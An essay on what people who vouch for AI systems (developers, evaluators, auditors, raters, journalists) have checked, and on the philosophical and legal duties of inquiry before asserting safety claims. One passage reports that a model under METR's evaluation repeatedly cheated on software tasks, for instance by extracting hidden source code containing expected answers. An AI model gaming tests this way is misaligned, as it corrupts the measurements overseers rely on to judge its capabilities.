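# What must be checked before vouching for an AI system: duties of inquiry, reliance on others' claims, and accountability

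## Who vouches for AI systems, and what they have usually checked

To vouch for an AI system is to make a claim about it that invites others to rely on the speaker for its truth. A company does this when it publishes a safety figure for its chatbot, as does an auditor who signs a report on the company or a journalist who repeats the figure as fact. Almost everyone who uses AI depends on such claims, because almost nobody can check the systems personally. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash has not tested it in thousands of conversations, and the clinic that recommended it probably has not either.

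Reliance means treating someone else's statement as true without checking it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common in AI, where people deciding whether to adopt a system use its developer's published results instead of running their own tests, partly because reading results takes no computing power. That is sensible so long as someone has checked the results. But the people who vouch for AI systems have often tested only part of what they describe, and some have tested nothing.

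A duty of inquiry is an obligation to look for evidence before asserting something, in addition to the obligation not to lie. How much a speaker must check depends a good deal on what kind of judgement they offer and what they were able to see.

### Evaluation, audit, rating, certification

People in the field use these words loosely, and a reader who takes "evaluated" to mean "audited" will trust a system more than the checks on it justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, distinguishes the terms more carefully than most. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Putting 500 medical questions to a chatbot and counting the bad answers is an evaluation, whoever does it. Verification means confirming that one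 specific claim is true. Someone could evaluate a chatbot for a week without verifying anything its maker said, if the maker's claims concerned other questions or an older version.

An audit is an independent check of claims or practices against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The criteria matter as much as the independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that says only that it "thought about safety" before a release gives an auditor almost nothing to check. They therefore want auditors to assess companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

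A rating places a system or a company on a scale, often beside its competitors. Raters could base their scores on tests, but in AI they mostly rely on documents. A judgement made from documents alone is called a desk-based assessment. A certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually with a mark that buyers recognise. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Manufacturers pay for its approval because customers avoid goods that lack a trusted mark. AI has little comparable certification. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher and auditor Deb Raji complained that there was little standardisation in AI audits and certification. More than a year later, Brundage and colleagues still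 called the standards nascent.

### What each of them gets to see

Developers see the most because they hold the model itself, the training records, the logs of real conversations and internal incident reports. They usually publish their findings in a system card, a document released with an AI system that describes its properties and risks. Users, policymakers, journalists and rating organisations draw on these cards.

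Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a typical account of a company's own tests before release. Part of its safety case relies on Anthropic's earlier judgment that a different model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions). Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying properties. A reader who repeats the conclusion about Opus 5 is therefore also vouching, probably without knowing it, for the earlier work on Fable 5.

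Developers have a conflict of interest when they write system cards for their own products. Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the organisation Humane Intelligence, told the 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". System cards also leave a lot out. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, and scored both on seven social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was getting worse on bias and environmental costs. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not establish where the training data came from or how content moderators were treated. Only the developers could disclose this, and in interviews they admitted that such disclosures get low priority unless a sale or a legal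 requirement depends on them.

Coverage is even thinner for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no safety results from the makers of 25 of its 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only three (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex) had documented outside testing.

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test or review its systems, vary widely in what they see. According to Brundage and colleagues, most have the same black-box access as any paying customer, meaning they send the model inputs and read the outputs. They often have only days for this, and rarely more than a few weeks. A small group has deeper access, including government bodies in Britain and the United States and a few private organisations. The best documented of the private organisations is probably METR, a US non-profit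 that measures what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for the work, though companies give it access and free usage.

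Even good access can leave an evaluator without a reliable measurement, as METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR (2026) had the final model, a version without the usual safety restrictions, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model kept cheating, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. METR declined to vouch for any of the numbers. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, and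 disclosed that it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Those scores come close to what auditors would call a developer assurance, a statement by a system's maker that an outside evaluator accepts without verifying. METR did nothing underhand in using them, since it told its readers. But someone who later writes that "METR found the model was not beyond the state of the art" leaves out where the evidence came from.

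Evaluators can also work mainly from documents. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about how much AI was speeding up its own research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. Reviewing documents can catch bad reasoning, but it is much worse at catching badly run tests, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, acknowledges in its guidance. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside work by purpose. Some assessors confirm the developer's results by re-running its tests or examining its methods. Others investigate the same question with their own methods. Others only provide expertise or extra staff, and may not be judging any safety claim. In all of these cases, a developer can truthfully write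 "external experts took part in testing".

Who pays the evaluator also matters. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, ranks evaluations by independence, from first-party (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). In everyday usage, people tend to call any outside evaluators third parties, whether or not the developer hired them.

Auditors and certifiers in older industries expect to see confidential material. A financial auditor reads a company's private records under strict terms, and investors who will never see those records rely on the auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues note that even in finance, the public tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise less. They found no AI audits yet in the full sense they argue for, with deep access to non-public information. The closest was the work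 behind METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic gave METR drafts of its own risk assessment with and without redactions. Brundage and colleagues place that work at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index grade AI companies by scoring their published safety policies. Brundage and colleagues found only limited attempts to add non-public information. The AI Safety Index also asks experts for their opinions, and some of them presumably have non-public knowledge, but this falls far short of a structured look inside a company. Ratings are easy to quote, so they reach a wide audience, including people who want to compare companies but have no time to read seven safety policies.

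Reporters, buyers' guide writers, civil servants who draft briefings and others who repeat a safety claim in writing usually see the least evidence of anyone who vouches for a system. They see a press release, a system card and perhaps a rating. Their readers are often the people furthest from the evidence, and a claim may pass through several parties before reaching them. For example, a developer runs a test and publishes a figure, a rating organisation awards a score based on that figure, a newspaper reports the score, and a hospital's purchasing committee cites the newspaper. All four have then vouched for the system, and their agreement can easily be mistaken for corroboration even though only the developer has examined it.

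### How much rests on public information

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments rest on public information and publicly accessible products. They think this work is valuable but insufficient. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to judge whether its result would hold in other settings, and an outsider cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld unfavorable results.

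The support for that "most" is less direct than it looks. They cite a count by Reuel and colleagues of who reports on social impacts. That count deliberately left out joint evaluations by METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and similar bodies, because those deal with other dangers such as biological weapons, so it omits the assessments most likely to involve private information. The rest of the case comes from a review of published practice and, where nothing was in print, from the writers' own experience. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research or SaferAI, so they have experience as evaluators, but their organisations would also have more work if auditing spread. Even so, the claim is hard to doubt, because deeper access requires a developer's consent, and in early 2026 the writers named only four private evaluators as prominent examples.

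The most thorough evaluations have gone further since then. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's chain of thought. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. But this was one evaluator working with four willing companies on one kind of risk, and it does little to help someone wondering about a medical chatbot.

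The matter is pressing because six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised under a White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). No deadline has been set for those auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

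### An invented case

Suppose a publisher of health guides wants to write, on a page about a medical advice chatbot, that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations. The publisher has only the word of the chatbot's maker for this figure. It has seen no tests or conversation logs, and it does not know who decided which advice counted as dangerous.

Suppose also that the figure is wrong and the true rate is 6%. If the publisher had seen the 6% and printed 1% anyway, it lied. If it knew it had no idea whether the figure was right, and printed it because it needed a number for the page, it was reckless. Recklessness is asserting something without caring whether it is true, or while aware of having no basis for it. If the publisher sincerely believed the maker but never asked what a reasonable health publisher would have asked, it was careless, or in legal terms negligent. Readers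 are equally misled in all three cases, but the publisher's state of mind and how much it checked are different.

A publisher who recklessly reports a rate of 0.4% is still at fault if that turns out to be the true rate. A publisher can also lie while printing a correct figure, by writing "our review found" above a number that nobody reviewed.

The hard cases lie between recklessness and carelessness, because a maker's word is some evidence. The maker has the logs and may well have counted honestly, but it also has a product to sell. The publisher therefore has to decide how much to check a claim like this one before printing it, given that a sick reader might act on it. If the publisher checks little and trusts the maker, the question remains whether that trust excuses the lack of checking or only explains it. If a reader follows dangerous advice and is harmed, the maker who supplied the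 figure, the publisher who printed it, or both must answer for the sentence.

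## Why inviting others to rely on you creates a duty to check

The health publisher that printed a safety figure with no basis was at fault even if the figure turned out to be right. This claim needs an argument, because readers of a true figure have a true belief about the chatbot. The English mathematician W. K. Clifford made the classic argument in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), using a story about a shipowner and an old emigrant ship.

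### The ship nobody inspected

Clifford's shipowner knew that his ship had often needed repairs and had not been well built. Someone had suggested that she might not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He told himself that she had come home from every earlier voyage and that Providence would hardly abandon so many families, and he sincerely came to believe that she was safe. She sank in mid-ocean and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". His sincerity did not excuse him, because he had reached his belief by stifling his doubts.

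Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He holds that the owner is exactly as guilty as before, only "not found out". The owner now has no deaths to answer for, but the safe arrival doesn't change what he ought to have done before the ship sailed, when nobody knew how the voyage would end. Likewise, a publisher who prints an unchecked figure that happens to be right still ought to have checked it.

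Clifford's other story is closer to the case of publishing a claim. On an island, a society of agitators accuses individual citizens of stealing children from their families to teach them a religion. A commission finds the accused innocent. It also emerges that the agitators could easily have found the evidence of innocence with a fair inquiry. The agitators believed every word they published, but their neighbours still stop regarding them as honourable. Here too Clifford changes the facts so that the accused are guilty after all, and his verdict on the accusers stays the same.

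From these cases he concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and he applied this principle to villagers talking in an alehouse. He wrote that a man too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe" anything about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), the duty he had in mind also requires people to gather evidence over time and stay open to more of it.

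The stories support a narrower duty, which is to check when there is reason for doubt, other people's safety is at stake and checking is possible. The shipowner had been warned, saved money by ignoring the warnings, and could have had the ship inspected. Without the warnings, his guilt would be much less obvious. The owner of a new ship with a clean survey has probably done nothing wrong if he skips another one.

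The duty to check before vouching does not depend on Clifford's sweeping principle about belief. Clifford considered the objection that the shipowner was at fault for sending the ship to sea, not for believing she was seaworthy. On this view, even an owner who is certain of his ship should have her examined before he trusts other people's lives to her. Clifford accepted this rule but thought it insufficient, because a man who is already convinced will not investigate fairly. Readers who think their private beliefs are their own business can reject the rest of Clifford's argument and still accept this rule about acts, which covers publishing a safety figure.

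He also thought that credulous people make their neighbours "ready to deceive". If publishers print whatever figures chatbot makers send them, the makers have less reason to count carefully.

### The cost of waiting

About twenty years later the American philosopher William James replied in *The Will To Believe* that Clifford had noticed only half of our duty. Avoiding error and finding the truth are separate aims, and we must pursue both. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also learns nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that none of them is wounded. A recent paper, *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, makes a similar point about people who hold back on vaccines or climate change: suspending judgement also needs justifying and is not safe by default. If a health publisher writes nothing about chatbots until it has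 tested all of them, its readers have only the advertisements to go on.

This is a fair point about silence, but it gives much less support to the publisher who wants to print the 1% figure. James allowed people to believe ahead of the evidence only when the evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is live (both answers seem possible to them), forced (not choosing amounts to choosing) and momentous. His main example was religious faith, and he conceded that in scientific questions waiting is almost always right. Somebody can read conversations to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and nothing forces the publisher to print the figure.

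James also defended a right to choose his own form of risk when he had a large stake in the outcome. But the publisher chooses the risk for the patient with the rash, who never learns that anyone made a choice. Clifford's shipowner did the same to the emigrants.

Some people have to decide before they have enough evidence. James mentioned law courts, which must rule on the best evidence available at the time. A clinic that has to choose this month whether to offer patients the chatbot is in much the same position. Clifford had already allowed for such cases, writing that it is often our duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence does not yet justify belief. The clinic can therefore offer the chatbot while telling its patients that the only safety figure it has comes from the maker.

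### What a flat statement implies

Clifford and James wrote mostly about belief. Recent philosophers have asked what a person needs in order to assert something, that is, to state flatly that it is so. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes his comparison of asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it.

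Much of the support for this rule comes from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to a flat statement, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. It would be absurd in the same way for a publisher to write, "This chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations, but we don't know whether it does," because the first half presents the publisher as knowing the rate and the second half denies it.

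This explains what is wrong with the lucky figure. Readers who believe it are right about the chatbot, but they wrongly think somebody at the publisher has looked into it. They therefore have no reason to look any further themselves, and they will trust the publisher's next figure, which may be wrong.

Williamson's rule is strict because high probability is not knowledge. As *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) summarises the view, a speaker can have excellent evidence and still break the rule. In a big enough lottery, for example, any given ticket is almost certain to lose, yet it seems wrong to tell its owner flatly, before the draw, that it will. Even if the publisher had established that nineteen makers in twenty report honest figures, it could write only that this figure is probably right, not that it is right.

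Jennifer Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argued that Williamson's rule condemns people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the publisher hires testers, reads ten thousand conversations and publishes a carefully prepared figure, which is false because of a fault in the logs that no one could have detected. Williamson has to call this a breach, though one excused by the publisher's reasonable conduct. Lackey would not, because she requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe. On her account the speaker need not even believe it, so an auditor whose tests found no problems may sign the report while still privately distrusting the company.

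Williamson's and Lackey's rules both forbid a publisher from asserting a figure it made up, even if the figure happens to be true, because the publisher neither knew it nor had a reasonable basis for it. The rules can give different results when the publisher has the maker's word. Lackey's rule permits the assertion if that word makes the figure reasonable to believe, though she has argued elsewhere that experts who know something only at second hand need more before they assert it. Williamson's rule permits it only if the maker's word gives the publisher knowledge.

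Matthew Weiner has defended the view that assertions need only be true, which would clear the publisher who guessed right. But nobody can follow that rule on purpose without evidence, so the publisher still risked breaking it. Other philosophers, including Herman Cappelen, doubt that assertion has a special rule and rely instead on general norms of cooperation and rationality. The best known of these norms comes from Paul Grice, who told speakers not to say things for which they lack adequate evidence. So the case against unchecked vouching does not depend on which of these views is correct.

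A publisher can obey any of these rules by saying nothing, though, because they limit when it may speak. None of them requires it to read the conversations.

### Whether anyone has to go and look

The best-known case against a duty to look for more evidence comes from Richard Feldman. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) holds that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the person has at the time. In *Epistemological Duties*, Feldman excludes moral and practical duties from epistemic duties, which concern knowledge and belief as such. In 2000 he wrote that whether to get more evidence is a moral or prudential question, in a passage quoted in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering* (Carolina Flores and Elise Woodard, 2023). On this view, someone who has read only the maker's press release, and is exactly as confident as a press release warrants, has met all their epistemic duties.

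This does not help the publisher much, because Feldman did not deny that people sometimes have a duty to investigate. He classed that duty as moral or prudential, and the risk that a sick reader will follow bad advice is a very strong moral reason to investigate. The publisher also fails Feldman's own test, because a seller's press release does not support an unqualified belief in the 1% figure, especially when the publisher knows there are logs it has never seen.

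If the duty to check is only moral, a publisher could argue that it lapses whenever the stakes look low. Hall and Johnson argued in 1998 that the duty is epistemic. They derived it from a more basic duty to believe truths, since anyone who must aim at true beliefs has a reason to keep looking for evidence. Flores and Woodard find this implausibly strong, and it is hard to see when it would let anyone stop, since the publisher could always read another thousand conversations.

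*The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (Jane Friedman, 2020) starts from inquiry ("zetetic" comes from a Greek word for seeking). Friedman's principle is that if you want to figure out the answer to a question, you ought to do what is necessary to figure it out. She imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To count correctly, she has to ignore almost everything else she could learn in that hour. Yet the usual rules of evidence always permit a person to form a belief when the evidence for it is excellent. So the rules of inquiry forbid things that the rules of evidence allow, and Friedman concludes that epistemology has left too little room for inquiry.

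Other philosophers have resisted Friedman's view. Arianna Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical, as Feldman held. Matthew McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, defends Feldman and Conee's account of justification against Friedman but makes some concessions about obligation, which he thinks is distinct from justification.

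Friedman's principle has a more basic limitation for vouching, because it binds only people who want to find something out. The publisher wanted a number for its page and was never curious about the rate, so it was not conducting an inquiry. Friedman mentions another way of reading such principles, on which a person must either take the means or give up the aim. Something like that suits the publisher well, which must either check the figure or stop vouching for it.

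Flores and Woodard offer an argument that applies even to people who never wanted to know. They begin by asking what makes gathering evidence so different from responding to it. The difference doesn't seem to be that we can always tell what evidence we have but not what else is out there, since people are often wrong about their own minds and often know of another source they could consult. It also doesn't seem to be that gathering evidence is something we do while responding to it just happens to us, since drawing the right conclusion from a lot of information takes work too.

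Flores and Woodard base their positive argument on how people criticise one another. If someone reasons badly from good evidence, we trust them less, and that loss of trust is itself a penalty. We do the same to people who gather evidence badly. In one of their examples, Claire gets all her nutrition news from a single source that tends to promote fad diets. When it recommends a spoonful of coconut oil in coffee, she believes the advice without looking anywhere else. The advice happens to have scientific support, but the source gives no good evidence for it. Once we learn where Claire gets her information, we trust her less about nutrition. Because we generally trust people less for gathering evidence badly, and have good grounds to, they conclude that there are epistemic norms on gathering evidence.

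Claire is in the same position as the lucky publisher, and the reaction to her seems right. A defender of Feldman might answer that Claire's real mistake is ignoring signs she already has that her evidence is thin. That may well be true of the publisher, but Flores and Woodard reply that some people have relied on a narrow set of sources for so long that they have no such signs, and we still think less of their judgement. Critics might also say that any duty to look comes from a person's job, but Claire has no relevant job.

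The two sides are closer than they sound. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that evidentialists must accept duties to inquire because, on plausible accounts of what it is to have evidence, having it sometimes takes inquiry. One test case is whether a publisher has the evidence in a maker's system card that sits unread in its inbox. A dissertation, *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence*, keeps Feldman's account of justified belief and adds a separate duty to acquire evidence. On that view, a publisher's belief could be reasonable given what it had read, even though it should have read more before going to print.

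### What people may expect of an auditor

Anyone in Claire's position would lose trust, whatever their occupation. That does not explain why an auditor who missed the true rate of 6% seems much more at fault than a newspaper columnist who missed it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of what people "should have known" explains the difference. Suppose a doctor prescribes two drugs that are dangerous together and has never read about the interaction. Nothing she knew pointed to the danger, but we still say that she should have known, because her patients could fairly expect her to keep up with such things. For Goldberg, what a person should have known depends on what others may legitimately expect that person to know, and a professional role brings many such expectations. Flores and Woodard draw the consequence that someone can be open to criticism for not gathering evidence even if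 they had no sign that it existed.

According to Flores and Woodard, Goldberg holds that an expectation is legitimate only if the practice behind it is ongoing and has standards that people grasp intuitively and do not widely question. The practice must also help people form true beliefs.

Suppose now that the maker's complaint log shows a true rate of about 6%, and that a note in the system card explains that the 1% figure covers only conversations in English. The auditor should have known about the log. Readers rely on auditors because auditors can ask for records that readers cannot see, so an auditor who never asked has failed them. The columnist did nothing wrong in missing the log, since nobody expects columnists to read confidential complaints. But people do expect someone who writes about a system card to have read it, including the notes, so both the columnist and the auditor should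 have known that the figure covered only English.

A speaker can take on a more demanding role through word choice alone. If a columnist writes "our audit found", readers may expect what they would expect of an auditor, and the columnist cannot later use being a journalist as an excuse for having done less.

The account is harder to apply when a role is new. AI auditing has few settled standards, so an AI auditor might say that nobody in the field asks for complaint logs and that readers were not entitled to expect it. One answer is that people who call their work an audit invite the expectations readers have learned from financial audits. Another is that a custom of not checking fails Goldberg's condition about true beliefs. This is probably more important, since it also applies to people who avoid the word "audit". Neither answer settles how many conversations the auditor should read.

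### When the maker refuses access

A duty to check could also do harm. The maker of a chatbot decides who sees its logs. If people may criticise a chatbot only after checking it properly, the maker can silence them by refusing access, and the worse the chatbot is, the more reason the maker has to refuse. People who want to praise it would have less trouble, because the maker will readily give them supporting evidence. Most outside evaluators get only the access a paying customer gets, so a strict duty would rule out much of what they have to say.

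Clifford's agitators could easily have got the evidence they ignored, so their case doesn't help us judge a critic whom the maker has turned away. Flores and Woodard would excuse a person who tries hard to meet a norm and fails for reasons outside their control, as this critic does. But this excuses only the failure to look. If the critic then writes that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 6% of conversations, readers will rely on a figure that the critic never measured.

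A stronger claim carries a greater duty to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, John Turri ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires. People often move down this scale. When asked "How do you know?", a speaker may fall back on "I think so" or "probably", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as replacing the original claim with a weaker one.

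Suppose a critic without access to a chatbot's logs asks it fifty medical questions and gets four dangerous answers. She can report that without qualification, because she knows it. She can add that the result would be very unlikely (less than one chance in five hundred) if the chatbot gave dangerous answers to only 1% of questions like hers. She cannot give a rate for all conversations, since her questions may be harder than the ones patients ask. She can also report that the maker refused to show her its logs.

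Goldberg has a different version of this reply. He thinks the standard for assertion varies, depending partly on what the people involved need to know and how good the available information is likely to be. So where everyone understands that outsiders cannot get the logs, an outsider may assert something on less evidence than usual. Turri keeps the standard fixed at knowledge, so a critic who lacks knowledge must say something weaker. Turri's version is safer for published claims, because readers may not know what outsiders can see. Goldberg's is also hard to apply to a medical chatbot, where the shortage of information lowers the standard and the patients' needs raise it.

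The maker also has a greater duty to check, because it holds the logs and offers a single figure to cover every conversation. The situation is still somewhat unfair to critics, because a maker that refuses them access limits them to narrower claims than its own, and narrower claims get less attention. Legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who test systems in good faith, would let critics gather more evidence from outside but would not give them access to the logs.

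## Fixing the claim and deciding how much checking it needs

The critic who put fifty questions to a chatbot knew what her result covered because she chose the questions and read the answers. The health publisher lacks that knowledge because somebody else wrote the claim it would print, that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations. It has to work out what that claim means before deciding how much to check, since a narrow claim may take almost no work to check, while a broad one may take more resources than the publisher has.

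### Taking the sentence apart

A reader could take almost every word in the publisher's sentence to mean more than the maker has measured. The entries in the last column below are invented, but each is an ordinary way to produce such a figure.

| Words on the page | What a patient will probably understand | What the maker may have measured |
|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot" | The version on the website today | A version from last spring, two updates ago |
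| "dangerous advice" | Anything that could hurt me | Answers that a grading program matched to a list of forbidden ones |
| "conversations" | Conversations like mine | Single questions in English, written by staff |
| "fewer than 1%" | A careful count | Two bad answers out of 250 |
| The flat statement itself | Somebody at the publisher has good reason to believe this | Nothing |

The sentence also leaves out who the users were. A rate for adults asking about rashes is little help to a parent who wants to know what the chatbot would tell a suicidal teenager, and nobody can learn from a rate for ordinary patients what it would do for a person trying to misuse it.

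*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives similar advice to people who run tests. This guidance, from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to acknowledge what they leave out, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. The guidance mostly concerns tests of what a model can do and leaves aside tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The publisher's figure describes that kind of likelihood, but this advice applies to it just as well.

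Once the publisher has the list, it can ask the maker about each row and drop the parts it cannot check. If the maker will say only that staff tested one version in March, the publisher can check a claim about that version in March and leave out today's version.

### What the law reads into a claim

In a 1984 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, held that an advertiser who makes an objective claim about a product also represents, at least by implication, that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC reasoned that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was no such basis. If an advertisement describes its support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that support. A maker who writes "tests prove our chatbot is safe" has therefore made two claims, and the one about tests can be false even if the chatbot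 is safe.

The advertiser must have the support before it publishes. Evidence that turns up later doesn't excuse a firm that had none, although the FTC, which has a limited budget, says it will often decline to bring a case if the claim has turned out to be true. Clifford similarly held that the shipowner who had no good grounds for believing his ship was safe was guilty even if it came home.

Wording a claim as an opinion gives only limited protection, as the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a document for investors that "we believe" its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued too. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement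 of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead people about the inquiry behind it. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, investors may have been misled, because they would expect the company to have done some real legal inquiry.

The more specific an opinion is, the more inquiry it implies. The Court compared a hypothetical chief executive who says she believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse with one who says she believes there is enough stock to meet demand. A reasonable person would suppose that the first statement followed a more careful investigation. Similarly, "we believe it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations" implies that somebody counted, while "we believe it rarely gives dangerous advice" implies much less inquiry.

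But the Court did not require a company to disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing what its opinion rests on or how tentative that opinion is. The Court was also more lenient than Clifford about luck, since someone who states an opinion she doesn't hold is not liable under the statute if the opinion happens to be right. The statute covers only the documents companies file when they sell securities, so it would not apply to a health publisher's web page. The Court said, though, that the ordinary law of misrepresentation follows the same principles, especially where the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks.

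A speaker who uses a technical term also commits to its definition. In *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), also known as *Shamoon v. General Motors*, investors sued over statements about the robotaxis of Cruise, a GM-controlled company. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". Level 4, a category in an engineering society's classification, requires the automated system to do all of the driving within the conditions it was built for, and to bring the car to a safe stop when it can't go on. The investors alleged that remote staff directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. The judge held that, if this was true, the cars plausibly fell short of Level 4, so the investors had adequately alleged that the Level 4 statement was false.

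The judge dismissed most of the claims about "fully driverless". Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, describe the difference as one between jargon that a court could not easily evaluate and plain English that it could dismiss as sales talk. But the judge's reason was that "fully driverless" had a definite meaning, which was that the car had no safety driver, and the investors alleged nothing that contradicted it. GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained the phrase that way, and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators. One executive went further, saying that the cars worked with "the human out of the loop", and the investors could pursue that statement because remote operators are humans in the loop. So a plain phrase can be testable too, and what it commits the speaker to depends on what the speaker has said about it elsewhere.

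The investors also lost on the claim that Cruise's cars were "safer than a human driver". They described plenty of erratic driving by the cars but gave no facts about how badly people drive, so the judge could not compare the two. The investors had to supply those facts because they were the ones suing. Under the FTC's rule, an advertiser making the same claim would need a reasonable basis for the comparison before printing it. Anyone vouching for a system should follow the FTC's rule, since readers are in no position to collect the facts needed for the comparison themselves.

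These rulings concerned the investors' allegations, which had not been tested at trial. The judge also dismissed the Level 4 claims against GM's own executives, because the investors had not shown that the executives knew of the problems or were reckless about them. Recklessness can support a finding of fraud, as New York's highest court held about auditors in *Ultramares* in 1931. In February 2026 the judge released GM and its executives from the case because they had not made the remaining statements, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). In June the investors were still asking to proceed as a class, according to Law360's timeline, *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

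Company lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, advise firms to look out for words such as "all" and "fully", which can make a general message testable, and to prefer plain, non-technical language in public. The software company GitLab won dismissal of a suit in 2025 partly because it had written "we believe" and "we think" about its AI products. The advice is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but vaguer statements are less useful to the patient, who wants to know how often the chatbot is wrong. A publisher that wants to inform people should choose the testable wording and then do the test.

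### How much checking is enough

Anyone with a duty to check needs some idea of when they have checked enough. The FTC's factors for judging whether an advertiser had a reasonable basis for a claim are a good start. They include the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. For AI systems, it helps to also consider how many people will rely on the claim and how easily they could find out for themselves that it was wrong.

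That last factor often separates cases that look alike. Suppose a reviewer writes that an AI tool produces good holiday itineraries. Thousands may rely on this, but they will notice a bad itinerary, and most will lose only an afternoon. If the reviewer instead writes that a tool gives good medical advice, a patient who gets bad advice about a rash may never learn that it was bad, or may learn only after ending up in hospital. The medical claim needs far more checking, even if both reviews have the same number of readers.

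Expert status raises the requirement. Under section 255.3 of the FTC's guides on endorsements, an expert who endorses a product in an advertisement must have used that expertise to evaluate it. The examination or testing must be at least as extensive as someone with the same expertise would normally need to support the conclusion. In one of the FTC's examples, an advertisement in which an "engineer" praises a car is deceptive if the endorser is a chemical engineer.

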